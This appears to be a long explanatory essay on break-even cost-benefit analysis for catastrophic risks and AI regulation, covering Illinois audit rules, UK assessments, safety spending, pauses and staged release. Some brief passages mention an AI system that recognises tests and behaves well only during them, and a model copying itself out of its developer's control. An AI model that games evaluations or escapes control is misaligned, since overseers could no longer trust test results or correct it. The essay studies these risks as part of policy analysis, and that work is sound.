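The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested using the same relationship to examine what governments already spend on catastrophic risks. Dividing the yearly spending S by the loss L gives the yearly probability that the spending implies:

p = S / L

For the Coast Guard's card readers, this calculation gives $26.5 million divided by $3.47 billion, or 0.76 percent a year, equivalent to one attack every 130.9 years. A regulator uses the result to ask whether a proposed rule can prevent that many attacks, whereas an analyst using Posner's method takes the spending as given and asks whether the implied probability agrees with what experts believe.

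Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. That spending implies a probability of 1 in 10 million a year. If scientists think the real probability is 1 in a million, the government appears to be underestimating the danger.

That conclusion may be wrong, because the formula assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fraction r, the spending breaks even at a probability of S/(rL). With r at one tenth, the implied probability rises to 1 in a million, which matches the scientists' estimate. Even if the implied probability were lower than their estimate, that wouldn't show that another $10 million would help, since the first $10 million may have paid for everything that works.

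The implied probability also depends on the size of the loss, which is hard to estimate. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $9 million puts the loss from human extinction at $72,000 trillion, 720 times the figure in the example, and would lower the implied probability by the same factor. But the $9 million comes from people in one rich country who accepted small risks, so it is a poor guide to what everyone would pay to avoid certain death. Posner's method is most useful for comparing spending on several risks with similar losses, because errors in L then partly cancel.

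### Whose judgement of plausibility

In *Breaking Bad* (2014), a reply to Sunstein in the *California Law Review*, the law professor Daniel Farber doubts that agencies can supply reliable bounds. Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to estimate the benefits, and Farber argues that it may be too optimistic to expect them to know the highest and lowest possible values.

People in an agency can also share blind spots. Staff who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as no risk. Farber lists several disasters that officials failed to anticipate, including the use of passenger planes as weapons and the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns. If those officials had agreed on an upper bound beforehand, it would have been too low.

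Farber is equally critical of comparisons with the value of a life. The $9 million figure measures the pay workers accept for taking small risks, while the value of protecting otters comes from sources such as tourism, the otters' effects on the ecosystem and people's wish to prevent suffering. In his view, comparing the two is like comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange.

The answer can also depend on the question's framing. Most people would say that a modest improvement in water quality isn't worth a human life. But Farber asks whether people would pay the price of a cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, anyone who says yes has valued the improvement at nearly $11 million a year, more than $9 million.

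Farber suggests asking a representative sample of the public what they would pay for the benefit, since an official's guess reflects the views of very few people. Sunstein distrusts surveys that ask what society should spend on one problem, because they leave out what else the money could buy. Both objections seem right, so a careful agency might use a survey to find a range of values and then check whether the break-even value falls outside it.

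Sunstein concedes that the method gives little help when an agency has no bounds and no good comparisons. He argues that publishing a break-even value at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. That is a real advantage over simply announcing that a rule is worthwhile. Farber replies that a written discussion of the uncertainties could serve the same purpose. He points out that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that break-even analysis improves decisions. Farber has no such evidence for his own alternatives either, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

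### Choosing between versions of a rule

A rule that breaks even is better than no rule, but another version may be better still. Farber draws this objection from the Justice Department's prison rape standards. Because the proposed standards passed the break-even test so easily, several commenters urged the department to make them stricter. It refused, partly because cost might keep some states from fully adopting stricter standards. Farber thinks this was a bad reason, since states that didn't fully adopt the standards wouldn't bear their full costs. He blames break-even analysis for making it easier to treat the decision as a choice between the proposed standards and none.

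The remedy is to apply the test to each additional step. Suppose the standards cost $470 million and prevent 5,000 victims a year, while a stricter version costs $900 million and prevents 6,000. Compared with doing nothing, the break-even values are $94,000 and $150,000 a victim, so both versions pass at any value in the department's range. But preventing the extra 1,000 victims costs $430,000 each. The milder version is therefore better if preventing a victim is worth $310,000, and the stricter one is better if it is worth $480,000.

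Sunstein agrees that agencies should choose the version of a rule with the largest net benefit. He also says bounds may show that a rule is worth its cost without showing which version is best.

### Small chances of very large harm

An agency can go wrong by comparing the break-even value with the most likely outcome. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and eliminates a danger that, without the rule, would have a 90 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion. The rule will probably cost more than it saves, but its expected benefit is $245 million. Farber warns that agencies tend to leave out unlikely disasters like this one when they decide which outcomes are plausible.

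Sunstein's version of the method allows for this, because it lets agencies use expected values as well as single estimates. But an agency that can't say whether the chance of the larger harm is 10 percent or 1 percent can't calculate an expected value. At 1 percent, the expected benefit is $69.5 million, and the rule doesn't break even.

One alternative that Farber describes is to judge each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with more weight on the worst for a more cautious decision-maker. In this example, adopting the rule costs $100 million either way. If w is the weight on the worst result, the loss from doing nothing is

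w × $2 billion + (1 − w) × $50 million

which exceeds $100 million when w is above 2.6 percent. The agency no longer needs a probability, but it has to choose w instead, and that choice has a threshold of its own. The method does make the agency write down the $2 billion case, which Farber counts as an advantage.

When quantified evidence can't settle a decision, Farber would defer to the preferences of elected politicians, which are written into many American statutes. The law behind the prison standards calls for "zero tolerance" of prison rape, which he reads as a reason to resolve doubts in favour of more protection. But Congress also wanted to limit how much the standards would add to prison costs, so even that statute doesn't specify how much more protection to require.

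## Applying break-even analysis to AI regulation and safety spending

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models (SB 315). Nobody knows how many catastrophes the audits will prevent, if any. The federal rules on fertiliser sales and port workers' identity cards raise the same difficulty.

### An annual audit for large AI developers

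*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an annual audit requirement that starts in 2028. It covers developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each year, they must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether they have followed their own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, and then publish a redacted copy of the report.

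Morrison Foerster gives no estimate of the cost, so suppose that such a duty costs $500 million a year, including any delay to useful products. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and that each life is worth $10 million, close to the value of a statistical life that US regulators use. The loss is then $1 trillion, and to break even the audits must cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

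$500 million / $1 trillion = 0.0005

which is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. How demanding that is depends on the probability without audits.

| Yearly catastrophe probability without audits | Share of the risk that audits must remove |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| Below 0.05% | Cannot break even |

If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, the audits have to prevent one catastrophe in 20 to break even. That rises to one in two if the risk is 0.1 percent, which is a demanding standard for a yearly inspection.

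An audit can prevent a catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a catastrophe would involve a company breaking its own framework, and then a 50 percent chance at each step that the auditor finds the breach, the company fixes it in time, and the fix is enough. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 5 percent chance that the audits would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The audits therefore just break even if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, and fall short by a factor of ten if it is 0.1 percent.

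Two features of the Illinois law could make the real share smaller. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million, so much of the pressure to fix a problem would have to come from publicity. The law also requires the frameworks themselves, and California and New York already make developers disclose safety practices, so the analysis should count only what the audits add to these requirements.

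The cost of the audit duty may fall over time. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future AI systems will plausibly be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. If that cut the cost to $50 million, the duty would have to remove only 5 percent of a 0.1 percent risk to break even. This would be a real saving only if the automated checks caught as much as the more expensive ones.

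### What official assessments have counted

Governments have published cost estimates for several AI rules, but it is hard to find one that calculates a break-even value for a catastrophe. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) explains how AI with human-level general intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and calls it "prudent and sensible" to prepare. But the only benefit in its totals is the extra profit AI companies would make if regulation led people to trust their products more and buy more of them.

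The table gives its central estimates for three ways of regulating AI, compared with doing nothing. All are present values over ten years.

| Option | Cost | Quantified benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203m | £36m | −£168m |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles, with central support (preferred) | £387m | £36m | −£351m |
| A new central regulator enforces rules like the EU's | £7,567m | £57m | −£7,510m |

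Every option has a net monetary cost, including the one the government preferred. Even the small benefit is uncertain, because it assumes that regulation would raise public trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the department gave that assumption its lowest confidence rating. The department rated the reduction in harm qualitatively, as low for the first option, medium for the second and high for the third.

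A break-even calculation would have shown how much harm each option had to prevent. If an AI catastrophe would cost £100 billion in present value, the preferred option has to cut the probability of catastrophe over the ten years by 0.35 percentage points to break even. Replacing that option with a central regulator would have to cut it by another 7.2 points, which seems far too much to expect. If the loss is £10 trillion, the extra cut needed is only 0.07 points, and a central regulator is worth considering seriously. The case against a central regulator therefore depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be, which the totals leave out.

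The department tried something similar for discrimination. It cites an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK economy £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1 percent of that, and regulation cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by a tenth, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. However, the department couldn't establish what period the £127 billion covers. If it is a yearly figure, the benefit over ten years is more than twice the preferred option's £351 million shortfall, but if it is a single total, the benefit covers less than a third of the shortfall.

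Elsewhere, analysts have mostly focused on costs. The annexes to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* report that the study behind the EU AI Act's impact assessment calculated only total compliance costs, which early estimates put at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for 2025. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its new rules on cybersecurity risk assessments and automated decisions. Those rules aren't mainly about catastrophes, so the economists had less reason to estimate the cost of one. The full EU and Californian assessments may contain more than these accounts mention.

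LawAI (2023), a research institute, wanted the since-revoked revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance for agencies, to make clear that a rule's "important" effects include possible catastrophes, even very unlikely ones.

### The case for spending much more

The same question applies to cost-benefit arguments for government spending on catastrophic risk as to the audits, but on a much larger scale. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States fund a programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

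Such an event would kill at least 5 billion people, and the world will have fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the event's probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. This exceeds the $400 billion cost, even though they don't count foreign lives or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

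These are cautious choices, but the 0.1-point figure is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that reflects our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

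The break-even value is easier to argue about. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points over the decade, or about 1 in 1,600. They use Toby Ord's estimates to put the total risk at about 1.85 percent a decade, so the programme has to remove about 3 percent of it. Many people would find that plausible for $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley's own best estimate is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, more than a quarter of the total risk, and that needs a much stronger argument.

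The parts of the programme also differ greatly. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the itemised budget of about $320 billion, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. By the same arithmetic, the AI part breaks even if it cuts the probability by 1 in 65,000, or about one seven-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply. That is a far smaller reduction than the rest of the programme needs, but there is also far less evidence for judging whether the AI spending would achieve it.

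The pandemic part has better support because pandemics have a historical record, and there is no comparable record for AI. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting their yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than that part of the programme costs. A sceptic can accept this argument without believing any forecast of an unprecedented disaster.

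Charles Jones (2025) starts with COVID in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* In 2020 the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He suggests that if the risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

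Ignoring growth and discounting, spending 5 percent of GDP a year for 20 years costs one year's GDP, so it breaks even only if it removes nearly all of a 1 percent risk. Spending 1 percent a year over the same period has to remove a little under a fifth of that risk. If the risk is 10 percent, spending 1 percent a year has to remove only about 2 percent of it. In Jones's full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios and combinations of inputs he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

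The COVID comparison shows that a rich country can give up this much in an emergency, but not that it got good value. People knew roughly how staying at home would slow an infection, whereas the best way to spend a similar sum on AI is far from clear. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, 600 times the assumed cost of the audits and 300 times what Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI. Shulman and Thornley added up the prices of particular measures, while Jones asks how much risk reduction would be worth buying if money could buy it.

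### When almost any rule passes

All these calculations divide a cost by a loss, and an analyst can assume a very large loss from an AI catastrophe. The next table keeps the cost of the audit duty at $500 million a year and the value of each life at $10 million.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
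| 34 million (a tenth of Americans) | $340 trillion | 1 in 680,000 |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 160 million |

In the last row, even a rule requiring companies to print their safety frameworks in larger type would pass if someone thought it had a 1 in 160 million chance each year of preventing extinction. Nobody can tell a rule with that effect from one with no effect, so any proposal could pass, and the test would then not help regulators choose among them.

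Shulman and Thornley raise a version of this problem against arguments that rest on future generations. If the loss of all future people counts fully, governments should impose extreme burdens on people now for tiny reductions in risk, such as building underground colonies whose residents may never leave. They avoid this by counting only present people and what those people would pay. This limit keeps the test meaningful for expensive programmes. By their cautious reckoning, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth it for a group of countries that shared the bill. The limit restrains cheap rules much less. The death of five in nine Americans would still be a loss of nearly $1,300 trillion, so a $500 million rule would break even if it cut the risk by only about 1 in 2.6 million.

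Some writers see the difficulty of measuring the danger as a reason for caution. Herzog (2024) concludes that prohibiting high-risk applications of AI is reasonable partly because their risk is so hard to quantify. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis among other methods and also favour caution, while keeping rules open to revision. But the effect of a prohibition on the danger is hard to quantify too, and caution supports a rule only if there is some reason to think the rule makes the catastrophe less likely.

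### Risks that the rule creates

A rule can also make a catastrophe more likely. Auditors need access to confidential information about dangerous models, which gives thieves another place to look for it. A clean audit may reassure a company's board when it ought to be worried. A rule that slows only the most careful developers may hand the lead to others. If such effects add h to the yearly probability, and the rule costs C against a loss of L, the reduction it achieves in other ways has to exceed

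C/L + h

Suppose h is 0.02 percentage points. With a loss of $1 trillion, the audits need to remove 0.07 points of risk instead of 0.05. The required reduction shrinks as the loss grows, but it never falls below h. With a loss of $340 trillion, the audits still need to remove just over 0.02 points, even though covering their cost requires almost no reduction in risk.

This largely answers the objection, because a bigger catastrophe magnifies the harm from a bad rule as much as the benefit from a good one. The larger-type rule no longer passes automatically. Someone who grants it a 1 in 160 million chance of preventing extinction has to explain why it couldn't be equally likely to cause it, perhaps by distracting a safety team at a critical moment. For very large losses, the money hardly matters and the decision depends on whether the rule reduces the risk overall.

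Costs can also cause deaths indirectly, partly because people with less money spend less on their health and safety. *Important question*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulation that imposes costs affects the risk of death, and that agencies should include this effect when they assess AI rules. Suppose one person dies for every $100 million of cost. The audit duty would then cause five deaths a year, valued at $50 million, and the required reduction would rise from 0.05 to 0.055 points. The effect is worth including, but it would rarely change the decision about a rule meant to prevent a trillion-dollar loss.

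### Evidence for this rule, and for its rivals

To judge whether annual audits make AI safer, a regulator needs evidence for each step in the chain, not just evidence that AI is dangerous. The first step is how often companies break their own frameworks. The Illinois law should provide some of this evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, every audit report must describe the company's material deviations, and from 2029 a state agency must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. If auditors keep finding serious breaches that companies then fix, the 5 percent looks more believable. Years of clean reports would be harder to interpret, because they could mean that companies are complying or that auditors are missing breaches.

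The audits also have to beat the alternatives. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Suppose reporting costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth $300 million. Suppose also that audits alone would cut it by 0.06 points, worth $600 million, and that both together would cut it by only 0.07 points, because they catch some of the same problems.

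Each measure passes the break-even test when compared with doing nothing. But once reporting is in place, the audits cost $500 million and add only 0.04 points, worth $400 million. The state should therefore require reporting but not audits.

If the loss were $10 trillion, the extra 0.04 percentage points would be worth $4 billion, and the state should require both measures. With losses that large, most sensible measures pass the break-even test, and the limit is more likely to be something other than money, such as the number of qualified people. Regulators can then rank the measures by how much risk each removes per auditor or per hour of a safety team's time. The size of the loss cancels out of that ranking, as it did for the donor when a pause had no downside.

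### Estimating the loss

The audit example assumes a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, but the Illinois law covers much smaller ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through a weapon built with a model's expert help or a model escaping its developer's control. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths amount to a $500 million loss, so the audits would have to prevent one such incident every year to break even.

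A forecast that sets a low minimum for harm can badly mislead a regulator. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is about 4 percent a year if spread evenly. If the event does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is about $4 billion a year, and audits costing $500 million a year must prevent one in eight such events to break even. If it kills only 50 people, the expected loss is about $20 million a year, and even perfect audits would cost 25 times what they saved.

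In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. They reason that analysts can't assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of, and that people tend to imagine only disasters like past ones. Under their proposal, one team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly.

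The model for this is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction so that insurers could work out which policies they would have to pay claims on.

Suppose that underwriters studied three AI scenarios and returned the following estimates.

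| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a regional power grid | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Engineered disease, soon contained | 0.2% | $200 billion | $400 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.01% | $5 trillion | $500 million |

The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a $500 million audit duty would have to prevent half of it to break even. Half of the expected loss comes from the pandemic, which is also the hardest scenario to judge. The share the audits have to prevent falls to 9 percent if the pandemic is ten times more likely than estimated, and rises to 91 percent if it is ten times less likely.

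The method can't remove that uncertainty, but it shows the regulator where it is. A detailed story also helps with the other half of the calculation, because readers can look for a point where an audit might have interrupted the events. If auditors could not have noticed anything in the pandemic story, its $500 million shouldn't count in favour of audits. Carpenter and colleagues add that the exercise can restrain pessimism as well as complacency, since some frightening ideas look less likely once someone spells out each step.

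There are reasons to be careful with the results. Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely, which is a good reason to keep the underwriters separate from the writers. The Atlanta question to insurers covered only losses, not the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent for only one of the two estimates that underwriters would have to make. Those losses were property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims, which are what insurers pay for. A regulator who used such figures would have to add the value of the lives lost, which in the audit example is the entire $1 trillion.

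## When the decision can be delayed, tested or revised

Illinois legislators don't have to know today whether their audits will work. The first are due in 2028, and legislators can amend the law once they see some reports. Many decisions about AI leave similar room to wait, run a test or start small. A single threshold between acting and not acting can then mislead, because the best choice near the threshold is often to find out more first.

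### From one threshold to two

A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can often order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer replace the single treatment threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

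Both thresholds come from setting expected values equal. As before, let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating the sick and H the harm of treating the healthy. Let d be the share of sick patients the test detects, f the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, and c its cost, including any risk or delay. Compared with doing nothing, the other two options are worth:

Treat at once: p × B − (1 − p) × H

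Test, then treat if positive: p × d × B − (1 − p) × f × H − c

Testing equals doing nothing at the lower threshold and equals treating at once at the upper one:

Lower = (fH + c) / (dB + fH)

Upper = ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − d)B + (1 − f)H)

If B is 4 and H is 1, the threshold without a test is 20 percent. The table shows how the range for testing changes with the test for these values.

| Cases detected | False alarms | Cost of test | Do nothing below | Treat at once above |
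|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.2 | 8% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 16% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.05 | 11% | 34% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.05 | 16% | 25% |

As the test gets more expensive or less accurate, the range shrinks towards 20 percent and then vanishes. Testing is worthwhile at some probability only if

c < (d − f) × BH / (B + H)

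The limit is 0.64 for the most accurate test in the table. No doctor should order a test that costs 0.05 unless its detection rate is at least 6 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

The donor choosing between the pause campaign and safety research can hold the money for a year, which works like a test. B is 0.018 units, H is 0.002 and the single threshold is 10 percent. Suppose the delay loses 0.0002 units, about 8 percent of what the campaign is worth at a forecast of 15 percent. If the year's evidence were as accurate as the best test in the table, the donor should wait at any forecast between 2.4 and 44 percent. If it were only as accurate as the worst test, the donor should wait between 8.6 and 11.9 percent, and a donor at 15 percent should fund the campaign now. A year of news about an event that has never happened is probably closer in accuracy to the worst test.

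### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold is for launching superintelligence now instead of never. He also considers launching it later, after safety work has lowered the risk. The cost of waiting is that people keep dying in the meantime. Launching becomes better than waiting any longer once the probability of catastrophe falls to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (A fall of 10 percent a year makes r about 0.105.) The table applies this formula with his death rates.

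| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

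The longest waits are justified when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting adds little protection, so it is better to launch while more people are alive to benefit. Very fast progress soon removes most of the danger, so a long wait is unnecessary. But an 80 percent risk justifies a long wait even if progress is slow.

Someone who puts the current risk at 50 percent should plan to wait about nine years whether the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. But the risk they should accept at launch is 32 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. A forecast of the rate of progress may therefore have little effect on the planned launch date but a large effect on how safe the system should be by then.

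Other assumptions change the wait by a few years. Discounting at 3 percent a year lengthens it from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. A medical breakthrough could matter more. Bostrom estimates that if people knew ageing-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. All these figures count only people alive today.

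Safety work is unlikely to reduce the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, with very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast gains for about another year, and much slower gains after that. If so, the best plan is usually to pause for months or a few years after the system exists but before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to finish the system sooner than people otherwise would.

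This advice to hurry and then pause is risky if the pause might not happen. Bostrom himself notes that any company's lead over the others is only a few months, so a company could not pause alone for long. A government that sped up development and then couldn't enforce the pause would have given up years of safety work, and would also lose the burst of safety work expected during the pause.

### A rule that responds to test results

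If developers fix a launch date in advance, they can't use what they learn before then to change it. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to his model. When the system first exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers this risk, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that time.

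Before the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. A single result changes the estimate a lot but leaves much uncertainty. It would take many tests to distinguish a system with a 10 percent risk from one with a 20 percent risk, because the first passes 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent.

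The best plan in this model is a rule for deciding at each moment whether to launch or keep waiting, based on the test results so far. It favors launching early if the system keeps passing tests and waiting if it keeps failing them. If the initial risk isn't high, the rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two. Compared with the best fixed delay, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall gain is small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The gain would disappear if the people in charge ignored the results.

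The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail the test more often than safe ones. A system that recognises a test and behaves well during it could pass every time, and following the rule would then mean launching the most dangerous systems early. In the notation of the medical case, d could be lower than f, and such a test is never worth running.

### Limited release before full release

Some harms appear only when people use a system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide in two stages. In the first, it either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. In the second, it uses the trial results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system.

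Suppose a full release would do 10 units of good if a system is harmless and 40 units of damage if it isn't. If the regulator can only allow or refuse the release, it should allow it when the probability of damage is below 20 percent. At 25 percent it should refuse, since the expected value is −2.5 units. But if a trial with 1 percent of users would reveal whether the system is harmless, the expected damage during the trial is only 0.1 units, and there is a 75 percent chance that the regulator could then allow a release worth 10 units. The trial is worth about 7.5 units before subtracting losses from delay, so the regulator should probably run it instead of refusing the release outright.

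A small trial may reveal nothing. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of learning something from μ users is

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a trial with 1 percent of that number has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and one with a quarter of it has a 50 percent chance. If trials also have a fixed cost, a regulator should neither release nor test some systems, which corresponds to the range where a doctor does nothing.

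Guerreiro and colleagues favour this procedure over a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than society about the risks. The regulator would need to know developers' beliefs to set the right tax, but it can't observe them. It can order a trial without that information. They compare the procedure to the practice of more than 50 financial regulators, which let firms try products on a limited number of customers, and to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Mythos model while it gathered information about the risks.

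This argument for trials depends on deployment being reversible. It also assumes that harm to other people rises in proportion to the number of users, which is reasonable for political polarisation or fraud but not for a model that could help one person build a weapon or could copy itself out of the developer's control. If a single user can cause the full 40 units of damage, a trial of any size carries a large part of the risk it is meant to measure. A regulator worried about such harms would need tests before any release.

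### The productivity of safety research as a threshold

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep two promises. The first is to cap the monthly risk that humanity permanently loses control of AI. The second is that development will reach every milestone at most 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead.

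The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI then takes 18 months to surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe along the way. The risk cap is about 5 percent a month for three leading companies combined. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows.

Gan sets productivity at 1 for research that, at companies' usual level of effort, removes 8.3 percent of all later danger each month. If companies put all their computing power into research with that productivity, getting below the cap would take 17.2 months. They have 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives a threshold of 0.57. If productivity is lower than that, no policy can get below the cap within the permitted delay.

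Passing this threshold isn't enough, because companies also need computing power to develop the system. Gan finds one policy that works when productivity is at least 0.69. Under this policy, companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the original AI development schedule a year late. Their computing power keeps growing during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half. Gan's results don't show whether any policy can succeed when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

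Halving the cap requires one more halving of the danger, which raises the threshold only from 0.57 to 0.67. Cutting the permitted delay from 12 months to 6 raises it to 0.72. Starting from a catastrophe probability of 5 or 25 percent instead of 75 doesn't change the threshold, but only because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two years, because they get no service until the system is finished in month 30. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least 1, companies could stop learning after 7.5 months with the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Evidence that safety research was that productive would therefore be worth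 nearly 9 percent of five years of AI services to customers, even if it didn't change anybody's forecast of catastrophe.

All these results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 18 months for full-speed development, the year of permitted delay, and the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent under outside assessment and a cap, which Gan used to set the productivity scale. If full-speed development took 36 months, the two thresholds would be 0.50 and 0.59, but the policy would lose 43 percent of services over five years. The policy also relies on early lessons applying to later systems. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as AI advanced, the policy could need a productivity above 1.

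Slowing AI development can do harm if nothing is learned in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, limiting the computing power for development raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems.

The best time to pause also has a threshold. A further month of pause is worthwhile if it reduces later dangers by more than the danger of running the present system for that month. With the usual level of safety research, this stops being true after 15.9 of the 18 months.

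In Gan's scenario, it is best to pause at the start, while Bostrom favours pausing near the end. The difference comes from how the productivity of safety research changes over time. If that research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately, so under these assumptions starting too early adds only 3 percentage points of risk.

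### How long an agreed pause can last

The table applies Gan's formula to pauses of different lengths at the start of the 18 months. It assumes that development after a pause follows the same path it would have followed without the pause.

| Length of pause | Usual level of safety research | Development computing moved to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% | 37% |
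| 12 months | 40% | 15% |
| 24 months | 18% | 3% |

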